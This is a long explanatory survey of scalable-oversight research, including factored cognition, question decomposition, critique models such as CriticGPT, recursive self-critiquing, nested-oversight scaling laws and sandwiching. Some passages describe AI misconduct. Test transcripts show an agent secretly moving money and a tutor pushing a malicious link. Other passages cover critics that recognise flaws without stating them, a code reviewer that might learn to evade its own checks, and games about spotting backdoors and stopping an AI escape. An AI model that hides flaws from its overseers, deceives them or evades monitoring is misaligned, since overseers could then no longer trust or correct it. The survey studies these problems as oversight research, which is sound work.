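In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought put much tighter limits on what people could see. The researchers built short arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews. Each argument was a tree, with the main claim at the root and supporting claims below it. A participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Suppose the main claim is that the reviewer would watch the film again, and the only support is that the reviewer liked the lead actor. Someone who hasn't seen the review can still tell that this support is weak.

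When participants saw only the main claim, they did no better than chance at judging whether it was true. With one or two levels of argument beneath the claim, their combined judgments were more accurate than chance across a range of settings. Ought concluded that this method can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but called the analysis exploratory and warned of methodological limitations.

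This is a modest success for participants who saw almost nothing, but it covers only half of what amplification needs. They checked the steps of a finished argument they were given, so the result doesn't show whether they could have divided up the question themselves.

### The dispute over whether problems divide

John Wentworth argues in his post *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* that most real problems do not divide into parts in the way these schemes need.

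The transit system from the 2018 paper is a useful test case because Christiano and colleagues wrote out a tree of subquestions for comparing two designs. Under total cost, they listed finding comparable projects and estimating interest rates on the debt. Under usefulness, they listed forecasting ridership, estimating how often the system would break down, and identifying groups of users whom it would serve badly. A helper can answer some of these questions separately, such as looking up interest rates without knowing anything about bus routes. Other questions depend on each other. Moving a line two streets over might change the construction cost, the number of riders and the damage to local shops, and a helper who only prices tunnels would never notice that a slightly more expensive tunnel doubles the ridership. The person at the top could ask about this, but only if they already suspected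 that the choice of tunnel affected ridership.

Christiano and colleagues based their optimism largely on human organizations, which often achieve far more than any individual could. They also thought that copies of a model would be easier to coordinate than employees. The copies have no conflicting interests or office politics, because each is trained only to answer the question it is given. They can also work one after another, which helps with problems that people cannot tackle in parallel. The analogy is weaker when each copy sees only its own question, because colleagues usually know what their project is for and pick up a lot of context that nobody writes down.

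Supporters also reply that small experiments with people are a poor guide. Amplification in theory uses an enormous tree of short contributions, which a few dozen participants with limited time cannot build. This is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard to confirm or refute. Even a person who works on a problem for years does so in short stretches, each starting from notes and memory. This suggests that all long thinking divides into parts, and that the important question is how much has to pass from each part to the next. In a relay, each person receives everything the last person wrote down, whereas strict factored cognition passes on only a question and an answer.

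### One question as a tree

Language models made such trees cheap to run. Much of the early work used "multi-hop" questions, which take several facts to answer. In 2020, Ethan Perez and colleagues worked on breaking these into single-fact questions without human-written examples. Perez also co-wrote *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a study at the AI company Anthropic. It used one model, a relative of Claude 1.3, in every role, guided by written instructions and 14 worked examples.

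The model first lists subquestions, some of which may refer to the answers to others. Fresh copies of the model answer the subquestions that don't depend on unanswered ones, each seeing only one subquestion. The first copy then uses those answers to rewrite the remaining subquestions. These steps repeat until the first copy signals that it has enough information. Finally, the model sees the original question with all the subquestions and their answers, and chooses an answer.

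One of the study's own examples needs only two lookups: were The Shins formed before Paramore? (Yes, in 1996 and 2004.) A slightly harder question, made up for illustration, shows how the parts can depend on one another:

- Did the same person win the US presidential elections held in the years Nancy Pelosi and Diana Ross were born? **Yes.**
  - Who won in the year Pelosi was born? **Franklin Roosevelt.**
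    - When was Nancy Pelosi born? **1940.**
    - Who won the 1940 election? **Franklin Roosevelt.**
  - Who won in the year Ross was born? **Franklin Roosevelt.**
    - When was Diana Ross born? **1944.**
    - Who won the 1944 election? **Franklin Roosevelt.**

The copy that names the winner of the 1944 presidential election is not shown the original question about Diana Ross. If another copy had wrongly given her birth year as 1948, this one would have been asked about 1948 and correctly answered Harry Truman. The final answer would then be no, even though only one copy made a mistake.

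### What isolation buys and what it costs

The Anthropic team wanted each part answered in isolation mainly to address a problem with chain-of-thought reasoning, not to improve accuracy. The steps a model writes out may not reflect how it reached its answer. It may have already settled on the answer, or used a hint from the user without mentioning it. A model that doesn't see the hint when it answers one part cannot be influenced by that hint.

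Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared an ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four test sets. In the first kind, the model wrote and answered subquestions in one continuous text, so it could see all its earlier subquestions and answers. In the second, separate copies of the model answered the subquestions.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one text | Subquestions, separate copies |
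|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that change after someone plants a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

A higher number in the middle row is better, because a planted mistake should change the answer if the model relies on its reasoning. Most of the improvement in that row came from using subquestions, whether or not they were answered separately. But the model became less suggestible to the user only when the subquestions were answered separately. When they were all handled in one text, the model was more suggestible than with an ordinary chain of thought.

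Answering subquestions separately also caused problems. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, failed to get an answer, and then asked the same thing again. In other cases, the answers supported several of the options.

The top row is a problem for amplification, which needs the divided system to outperform the model working alone. Separate copies beat the model by 2.1 points when it answered directly after seeing worked examples. But the model did better than the copies when it could write out its own reasoning, so imitating them would have made it worse. The researchers also chose two of the four test sets because the questions suit step-by-step reasoning or decomposition, so the conditions were favorable. The experiment involved no training, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought that training a model to decompose questions might narrow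 the gap.

### Letting a person design the split

Ought instead had a software developer design the decomposition for language models. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) worked on questions that came up in building Elicit, Ought's AI research assistant. One task was to describe the placebo used in a medical trial. The developer starts with a simple decomposition, such as having the model find the most relevant section of the paper and then describe the placebo from that section alone. The developer runs this on many papers, compares the results with known answers and looks for the step that failed. If the model tends to pick the wrong section or confuse two experiments, the developer can add steps that list the experiments and ask about each one separately, then repeat the process.

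On papers held back for testing, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on questions about placebos and from 53% to 70% on whether participants had stuck to their treatment. On questions about language-processing papers, it rose from 38% to 69%. These gains are much larger than those in the Anthropic study. Reppert and colleagues said their decompositions helped mostly by getting the model to use long texts more effectively. This is a narrower benefit than a general ability to solve harder problems, and it should shrink as models get better at reading long documents.

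The work resembles amplification less than its name suggests. The developer always had the correct answers and used them to decide which decomposition was better. The developer also designed one procedure for a whole class of questions, whereas a person using amplification must work out how to split whatever question comes up. Reppert and colleagues hoped that models would eventually take over the design work.

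They also cited a 2022 study by Ofir Press and colleagues, which looked at questions for which a model had answered every subquestion correctly. The model still got about 40% of the full questions wrong, though writing out the reasoning narrowed this gap. A system that splits questions into parts can therefore answer every part correctly and still fail when it combines the answers.

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model to split tasks into parts in a way meant to help people. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025), Mai, Kaczér and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models can learn to divide tasks into pieces that a human-level AI could solve.

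### How a split can lose the question

A model that splits a question into parts can leave out what the person wanted to know. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answer them and state its confidence in each answer. When its confidence was below 0.8, it passed the subtask to a paid online worker, who could see the whole question and the full list of subtasks. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers. Questions had about nine subtasks on average, and people had to answer fewer than two of them.

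Xu and colleagues tested this only on questions where GPT-5-mini's confidence was lowest. The table compares majority votes of unassisted people with the results of delegation. The last column also includes questions from pilot rounds.

| Test set | People alone | With delegation | Subtasks passed to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up and combine) | 45% | 55% | 48.6% |
| QuALITY (questions about long stories) | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.5% |
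| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) | 0% | 18.2% | 32.6% |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles and reasoning) | 28.3% | 26.1% | 23.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50% | 8.3% | 21.2% |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 57% | 0% | 4.0% |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 17% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |

For the last three sets, people read a transcript and decided whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. With delegation, every answer was wrong. The paper's introduction reports a change of zero points, but its detailed analysis shows accuracy falling to zero. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about topics such as weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account, and the 14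 subtasks covered topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks. GPT-5-mini was confident about all 14, so none went to people. None of the subtasks in either case was to check whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

On QuALITY, one of the successes, GPT-5-mini passed almost nothing to people, and the final score was the same 62.5% that it reached alone. Delegation improved on the people's score there mainly because the model's answers replaced theirs. FACTS Search is a better example of cooperation, because people did nearly half of the subtasks, often with a web search, and the combined result beat both the people alone and the model alone, which scored 30%. But the samples are tiny. Going by the percentages, a ten-point gain on FACTS Search is two questions out of 20, and the three deception sets had only about 17 questions in total. The deception result is convincing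 mainly because the subtasks show what went wrong.

The GPQA result supports the critics of decomposition more directly. Most of the questions on which decomposition failed required several expert judgments at once, such as reading a molecule's spectrum while working out its symmetry. In some cases, GPT-5-mini confidently answered every subtask and still got the question wrong, and nothing in the final step could catch the error. The comparison may exaggerate the harm. The correct option always came first in this set, and some unassisted people may have noticed, though Xu and colleagues doubted that this made much difference.

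In a follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini state the overall objective before dividing a task and explain how each subtask related to it. Gemini could also divide unresolved subtasks further. Across 3,957 questions in safety-related areas, the majority answer from three people was right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone, where an overseer is most useful, people's accuracy dropped from 36.2% without the help to 21.8% with it. The drop is large, though other differences between the groups may have contributed to it because Shi and colleagues did not assign people to the conditions at random.

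This is probably because people had little left to do. In one of the test sets, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtask answers in advance, so people mostly reviewed its work. In the Anthropic experiment, by contrast, a misleading suggestion didn't sway the helpers because they never saw it. Showing people the whole tree, including the model's answers, gives them context but also exposes them to the model's mistakes.

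### Closing the loop

These experiments divided questions and combined the answers, but left out amplification's other two steps, distillation and repetition. As a precedent for distillation in language models, Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Charlie Snell and colleagues, which improved answers through decomposition and then trained the original model to give the better answers directly. Repetition would be harder to add because each round would need harder questions, subquestions suited to the improved model, and some assurance that errors from the last round were not building up.

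Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, used a different part of amplification to help people without technical training specify a website. A model breaks the user's vague request into a tree of small decisions and asks about them one at a time, mostly by offering options to choose from or rank. The user can also reply "don't know" or "don't care." The model revises the rest of the tree after each reply, then writes a requirements document at the end. In tests on 37 websites, with another model playing the user, documents written by GPT-5 met 67.0% of the user's hidden requirements, up from 50.3% after an ordinary conversation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share rose from 35.9% to 55.4%.

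In Zhou and colleagues' system, the person answers the questions at the bottom of the tree, whereas in amplification the person divides the question and combines the answers at the top. Zhou and colleagues also report improving the system through reinforcement learning, using only feedback from users during the interaction. That comes close to the 2018 condition that the training signal should come from assisted human judgment. But this is not distillation, because the model learns to ask the person better questions rather than to do without them.

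Mai and colleagues sketched a complete training procedure but did not run it. A planner model divides a hard task into parts, a human-level AI solves and judges the parts, and the planner combines the solutions. They pointed out that this can go wrong even if every part is fine. For example, an agent booking dinner for a group might have three harmless subtasks: asking people which restaurants they like, finding one that suits everybody, and booking a table. If the agent books before finding that restaurant, it reserves a table at every restaurant anyone mentioned. The human-level AI would not detect this because it judges only the parts. The planner's reward therefore also includes a rule-based verifier's check of the finished solution, which brings back the external standard that amplification was supposed to avoid.

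### Is reasoning training a form of amplification?

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested that AI companies might arrive at something like amplification in a different way. Models such as OpenAI's o1 answer hard questions better if they write out long reasoning first. Ord compared this with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, which began as an untrained network. By itself, the network could only guess at good moves and estimate who was winning. Combined with a search through thousands of possible continuations, it played much better, but slowly. In each round, DeepMind had this stronger combination play 25,000 games against itself, then trained the network to predict the moves the search favored and the winner of each game.

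After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. After 40 days and, by Ord's estimate, nearly 2,000 rounds, it stopped improving. With search, its rating was 5,185, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. The network alone, choosing moves without search, reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional, because it had learned to do much of what once took a long calculation.

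In Ord's version for language models, long reasoning replaces the search. A company would let a model such as GPT-4o reason at length, train a new model to give the resulting answers immediately, and then repeat the process with the new model. Ord presented this as a possibility, not a description of what companies were doing. The process might stall early, cost too much per round, or work only in mathematics and programming.

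As in 2018, a slow system built from many calls to a model teaches a fast one. Christiano and colleagues noted that the key difference from AlphaZero is that Go supplies an external objective. AlphaZero's network learns from the actual result of each game, and its search relies on the network's predictions of that result. Game results would soon correct a search that misjudged who was winning.

Reasoning models are often trained with a similar outside check on their answers. DeepSeek-R1, as Mai and colleagues describe it, learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with a verifier scoring its solutions. Ord likewise expected the method to benefit from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. This kind of training is closer to AlphaGo Zero than to amplification. It also fits a 2023 warning by Reppert and colleagues that training on outcomes would eventually outperform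 methods that supervise each step, unless someone built much better tools for supervising steps.

One could remove the verifier and train each new model on the conclusions its predecessor reached after long reasoning. Ord considered something similar for essays, with models drafting, editing and then grading the results for originality and insight. This would need no answer key, but it would still lack the person whose choices set the standard in amplification. The model's standards would come from its earlier training, and more rounds of the same reasoning could reinforce any blind spots.

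Christiano and colleagues also wrote that with an external measure of quality, nobody would need a person to propose how to split up a question, because an AI could search for whatever scored best. AI companies therefore have little reason to use amplification as its inventors described it when answers are easy to check. They would need it for questions like the one about the transit system, but experiments with split-up questions have been least encouraging for questions of that kind.

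## Models that write critiques to help human judges

Recursive reward modeling needs a less ambitious kind of decomposition than amplification does. Its assistants only help a person judge a finished product, such as a transit system design or a novel, so nobody has to divide up the work of producing it. Leike and colleagues imagined many kinds of help, including checking a research paper's experiments, clarity, novelty and accuracy in reporting its results. After the book project, researchers at OpenAI narrowed the help to written critiques. A critic model points out flaws in another model's answer, and a person decides whether the flaws are real.

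An answer followed by one critique is in effect the shortest possible debate. As in longer debates, the hope is that people can confirm flaws they would not have found themselves.

### Learning to criticize summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues used questions that each asked for a summary of one aspect of a text. In one example, a villager told a story about a quiet king named Steve, and the question asked for the setting. The model answered that the story took place in a medieval kingdom. A helpful critique was that the answer should mention the video game Minecraft, since the king is its main character.

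The researchers broke the work into several tasks:

| Task | What the model sees | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Text and question | An answer |
| Critiqueability | The above and an answer | Yes or no: does the answer have flaws? |
| Critique | The same | A description of a flaw |
| Helpfulness | The above and a critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? |
| Refinement | The same | A better answer |

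Labelers did all of these tasks, and a model learned to imitate them without reinforcement learning. The team collected the data in rounds. A model trained only on the base task wrote answers for labelers to criticize, and a later model wrote critiques for labelers to judge. One model learned all the tasks jointly, so anything it learned that was useful for answering was also available for criticizing.

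In the main experiment, labelers looked for flaws in summaries. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, ranked by how helpful the model predicted they would be, and could adopt, edit or ignore them. Labelers with this help wrote about 50% more critiques. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for labelers working alone, and gave those summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious.

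People shown a list of critiques might accept bad ones, so Saunders and colleagues also tested labelers on planted flaws. Some labelers wrote deliberately misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw, and recorded it. Other labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

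People could already judge these summaries in about ten minutes at most, and Saunders and colleagues warned that the benefit might not carry over to harder tasks. Training a reward model also usually requires a choice between two answers, which is a step beyond finding flaws. The team had first tried to show that critiques improve such choices, using the combined verdict of five unassisted labelers as the truth. Critiques written by people helped significantly. The model's critiques produced only a small gain that could have been due to chance, and the team dropped the experiment because it required too much labeling.

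The results on model size were more encouraging. Larger models more often wrote helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticize. Labelers found nothing to criticize in over 30% of the best models' answers, compared with under 15% of the weakest models' answers. The self-critique result matters because the critic and the model it criticizes may be equally capable. However, Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect the trend to always hold, and people still wrote considerably more helpful critiques than the best model did.

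### Flaws that a model recognizes but does not state

A critic can only help with the flaws it mentions. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared the same model's abilities to generate answers, discriminate good answers from bad ones, and write critiques. To put all three on one scale, they sampled two answers to each question and measured how much each ability helped to choose the better one.

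Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. If it answers each question twice, independently, one answer will be right and the other wrong in 48% of cases. The choice between the two answers matters only in these cases.

- **Generation:** choosing at random leaves accuracy at 60%.
- **Discrimination:** the model scores each answer for flaws, and the better score wins. If this picks the right answer in three quarters of the mixed pairs, accuracy is 72%.
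- **Critique:** the model criticizes each answer, a person checks the critiques, and the answer with the less serious valid flaw wins. If this picks the right answer in two thirds of the mixed pairs, accuracy is 68%.

The four-point difference between 72% and 68% is the gap between recognizing a flaw and stating it. In the real experiments, this gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. The gap can be negative because critiques get help from a checker in this comparison. The model can make a claim it is unsure of, such as that the sixth digit should be a 4, and the checker will confirm or reject it.

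As models grew, the gap stayed about the same for summaries. It may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks, but it widened on RACE, so there was no clear sign that larger models would close it.

If a model recognizes flaws that it does not state, feedback from a person who relies on its critiques can reward those flaws. For example, a programming model might write code that fails on a rare input but, when asked for a critique, mention only a confusing variable name. The person fixes the name and approves the code, and training makes similar code more likely. This can happen without any attempt to deceive, because some judgments are hard to put into words. A person can tell at a glance that a photograph shows a cat but struggle to explain why it isn't a dog.

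The model's yes-or-no judgment could serve directly as the reward, without a written critique, but the model learns to make that judgment from human labels. If no labeler knows about a security hole, the labels will teach the model that code containing it is fine. A critic might still do better, because a person could confirm the hole once the critic described it. Saunders and colleagues therefore wanted to improve critiques as much as possible, even where the model's yes-or-no judgments looked stronger.

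The researchers also tried a simplified two-step debate without a person. The model had to tell honest summaries from misleading ones by writing critiques and scoring how helpful they were. Sampling more critiques improved its accuracy, but only up to a level below that of its plain yes-or-no judgments. The researchers concluded that recursive reward modeling might be easier to start with than debate, because a person who can look through several critiques does not need a model that scores them reliably.

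Later attempts to train critics found a similar gap between judging answers and writing effective critiques. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic rewarded for correct verdicts learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved slowly when the reward depended on convincing a model judge, perhaps because the judge was unreliable or hard to persuade. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that rewarding a critic only when its advice leads to a correct answer does not produce good critics, because learning to judge answers conflicts with learning to give useful advice.

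### CriticGPT and bugs in code

The next OpenAI study used reinforcement learning and a more practical task. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic from the GPT-4 family, called CriticGPT, to review programming answers written by ChatGPT. Contractors had trouble rating critiques of ordinary code, because they often could not tell whether an obscure complaint was right or whether a critique had missed something important. The researchers solved this by planting bugs:

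1. A contractor edits an answer to insert a subtle bug and describes it as a code reviewer would. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractor rates several model critiques of the altered code, knowing what they should have found.
3. The critic trains on these ratings in the usual way, through a reward model and reinforcement learning.
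4. When the critic is in use, a search generates 28 possible critiques and picks one by the reward model's score, plus a bonus for each passage it comments on.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors did, and raters preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match the trained critic on planted bugs through size alone. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

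Raters preferred the model's critiques in 63% of cases on code with natural bugs, which are mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself. But this test set contained only mistakes that a contractor had already noticed, so it could not show whether the model finds natural bugs that people miss.

In another experiment, OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless," most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these reviews, the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, the rating was similarly low only 6% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged and the reviewers had just read the critiques.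 CriticGPT still found hundreds of errors in data that OpenAI would otherwise have treated as perfect.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. Critiques that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also made more false claims. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by changing the bonus for length, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data. Finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting.

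Contractors who started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did. According to The Decoder, reviews by these human-AI teams beat those by unaided people in 60% of cases. But the teams' reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. Contractors often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own, so they mostly acted as a filter. Filtering works well against invented bugs, but it usually doesn't catch bugs that CriticGPT overlooked.

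Critiques also fall short of Leike and colleagues' requirement that the evaluation cover everything that matters, because a critique lists only the flaws that the critic reports. If a critique of a novel does not mention the ending, the reader cannot tell whether the ending is good or the critic did not examine it. In an early test by Saunders and colleagues, labelers found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four model critiques and 1.31 with eight, so four critiques had clearly not covered everything.

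A filter also depends on the person's ability to reject bad advice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who receive a ready answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to it, which could remove the benefit of involving them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found this effect in people who saw a model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning. When the model was wrong, they did worse than people without help. In the delegation study by Xu and colleagues, showing people the model's outputs directly raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right. On questions the model got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

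A critique leaves more of the judgment to the human than a full verdict does, but a confident description of an imaginary bug could mislead people just as a verdict could. If the critic misleads labelers in the same direction, their errors will not average out, and training will reinforce them. McAleese and colleagues raised this possibility themselves.

### Critiques of critiques

A person who cannot evaluate a critique might get help from another critic. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether each further level of critique makes judging easier. Two participants, or two runs of a model, answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning. A critic compares their responses and gives its own answer. A critic at the next level compares two such critiques, with the original responses still in view, and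 gives an answer too. More levels can be added in the same way.

Thirty-two university graduates took part, with 64 questions in each subject. In the first two rows of the table, people judged other people's work. In the other rows, they judged answers and critiques from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, on harder questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Material judged | No help | Two answers | Two critiques | Two critiques of critiques |
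|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| People, English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Smaller Qwen, mathematics | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Smaller Qwen, English | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| Larger Qwen, mathematics | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| Larger Qwen, English | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Each extra level adds work, so Wen and colleagues compared the levels with majority votes that took about the same total effort. In mathematics, the last level reached 93.8% accuracy, while a vote among seven independent answers reached 85.9%. But a vote among three judgments from the second-to-last level reached 91.2%, less than two questions short of the last level.

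With material from the models, most of the gain came from just seeing two answers. The last level was worse than the one before it in three of the four rows. Wen and colleagues had also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. This left out the most worrying case for oversight, in which a model makes the same mistake every time and its critiques all support the mistake.

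In a test with models in every role, Qwen2.5-14B gave the correct answer 98.4% of the time when it compared two correct answers. With one correct and one incorrect answer, it was right 55.5% of the time, little better than chance. When both were incorrect, it was right 1.1% of the time. Further levels barely changed these figures, so the model mostly repeated whatever the answers it received agreed on. The researchers had only prompted this small model, and one trained for criticism might do better.

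### Estimating the strength of a chain

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how likely a chain of overseers is to hold. In what they call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. From the results, they gave every model separate ratings for the two roles, using the Elo scale from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

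p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

where G is the overseer's rating and H is the opponent's. Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point advantage gives about 91%. Engels and colleagues then estimated how the ratings in each game rise with general ability, for which they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

The chance that a whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps narrows the capability gap between each overseer and its opponent, but also adds more chances to fail. Suppose an overseer in a game has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and ratings in both roles rise point for point with general ability. Against a model 400 points more capable, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 58%. With four steps of 100 points, each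 succeeds 85% of the time, but the whole chain only 52%.

Using the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated these chances of overseeing a model 400 points more capable than the first overseer:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the player secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
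| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate has a far higher estimate than the other games mainly because its judge chooses between two sides and would be right half the time by guessing, while random play almost never wins in the others. The estimate for debate is barely better than chance.

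The researchers ran only single steps and calculated the rest. Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent, but a mistake at one step might make later mistakes more or less likely. The calculation also assumes that winning a game makes the next model trustworthy. In Leike and colleagues' proposal, training has to make the next model trustworthy, but neither Engels and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues trained a chain of models.

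### Critics in real training

In the two OpenAI studies, researchers trained critics but did not use the assisted judgments to train a better summarizer or programming model. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal test would compare programming models trained with and without critiques. Because this was too expensive, they assumed catching more bugs would lead to better models. They described critiques as only the first step of recursive reward modeling.

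The Chinese company DeepSeek has since built something closer to a chain, for mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), experts first scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. A critic, called a verifier, learned to list a proof's flaws and predict the score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, so it could invent a flaw in a bad proof and still earn full reward by predicting the correct score.

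Experts therefore also graded the verifier's critiques, and a meta-verifier was trained to predict those grades. The verifier's reward became its score for grading the proof accurately multiplied by the meta-verifier's score for its critique. Its reward could now fall from 1 to 0 if it correctly gave a proof 0 but cited a flaw that did not exist. The average quality of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs, although critique quality was measured by the same meta-verifier used in training.

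The verifier then provided the reward for a model that writes proofs. As that model improved, its mistakes became harder to find. For each new proof, the system generated many critiques, and the meta-verifier checked them. If enough valid critiques agreed on the lowest score, that score became the label for further training. If no critique found a real flaw, the proof counted as correct. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels entirely replaced human ones, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

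DeepSeek's work goes further than the OpenAI studies because critiques shaped the model that produces the answers, and another model checked the critiques. It is also some evidence that errors need not grow from round to round. But DeepSeek's models did the judging, which recursive reward modeling leaves to a person. Experts could still check samples of the results, though this is much easier for competition proofs than for a transit plan.

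*EnGRICH* (2026) also uses human judgment to train a model that then judges alone. It extracts general criteria from critiques written by people, uses those criteria to train a reward model that writes its own critiques, and then uses the reward model to train a policy.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice." OpenAI instead trained a code reviewer as part of its Codex programming models. The reviewer can search a whole project and run the code. It helps engineers decide whether to accept a change, while separate automated checks provide rewards during training. Those checks should catch as many errors as possible, even if they raise false alarms. But engineers would soon ignore a reviewer that was often wrong, so OpenAI accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs.

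By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led someone to revise the code, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. Because the same model writes and reviews the code, Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to avoid its own checks. They took the similar revision rates as a sign that it was not. However, bugs that the model misses both as a writer and as a reviewer would not show up in these rates.

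## Testing whether non-experts can supervise a model that knows more

OpenAI's critic models mostly reviewed summaries and code that people could already judge, given enough time. But the 2018 proposals were meant for systems more capable than their supervisors, and in 2021 no AI system was more capable than people in general. That year, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy suggested in a post called "The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models" that researchers could practice on models that already knew more than some people about particular subjects.

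Cotra's main example was health advice. GPT-3 had been trained on far more text about symptoms and remedies than the average Reddit user has read. But it had learned to continue text, so it tended to answer like a random internet user. Someone without medical training who wanted its best advice could not easily tell whether they had received it. Even doctors would have this problem with a system that knew more than any of them.

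### Between non-experts and experts

Cotra's proposal, called sandwiching, uses a task on which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model, using any method they like. The experts may only score the result, and the non-experts may not use anything the experts have written. In one of Cotra's examples, people who can't program try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could. In another, people who barely know French try to train a model to translate into it.

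Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned this into a research procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work on the model until they are convinced it performs well, and then experts check its performance. In the outer loop, researchers improve the method and run the inner loop again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, because no expert could check a system that outperforms all of them.

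An early objection was that ordinary life is full of sandwiching problems that nobody has solved. For example, a business owner who is also a legal expert will usually end up with a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, because neither of those two knows both the law and what the contract should achieve. Sandwiching also requires experts who agree on what counts as a good answer, which is more realistic for medicine than for moral questions.

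### Exam questions and five-minute stories

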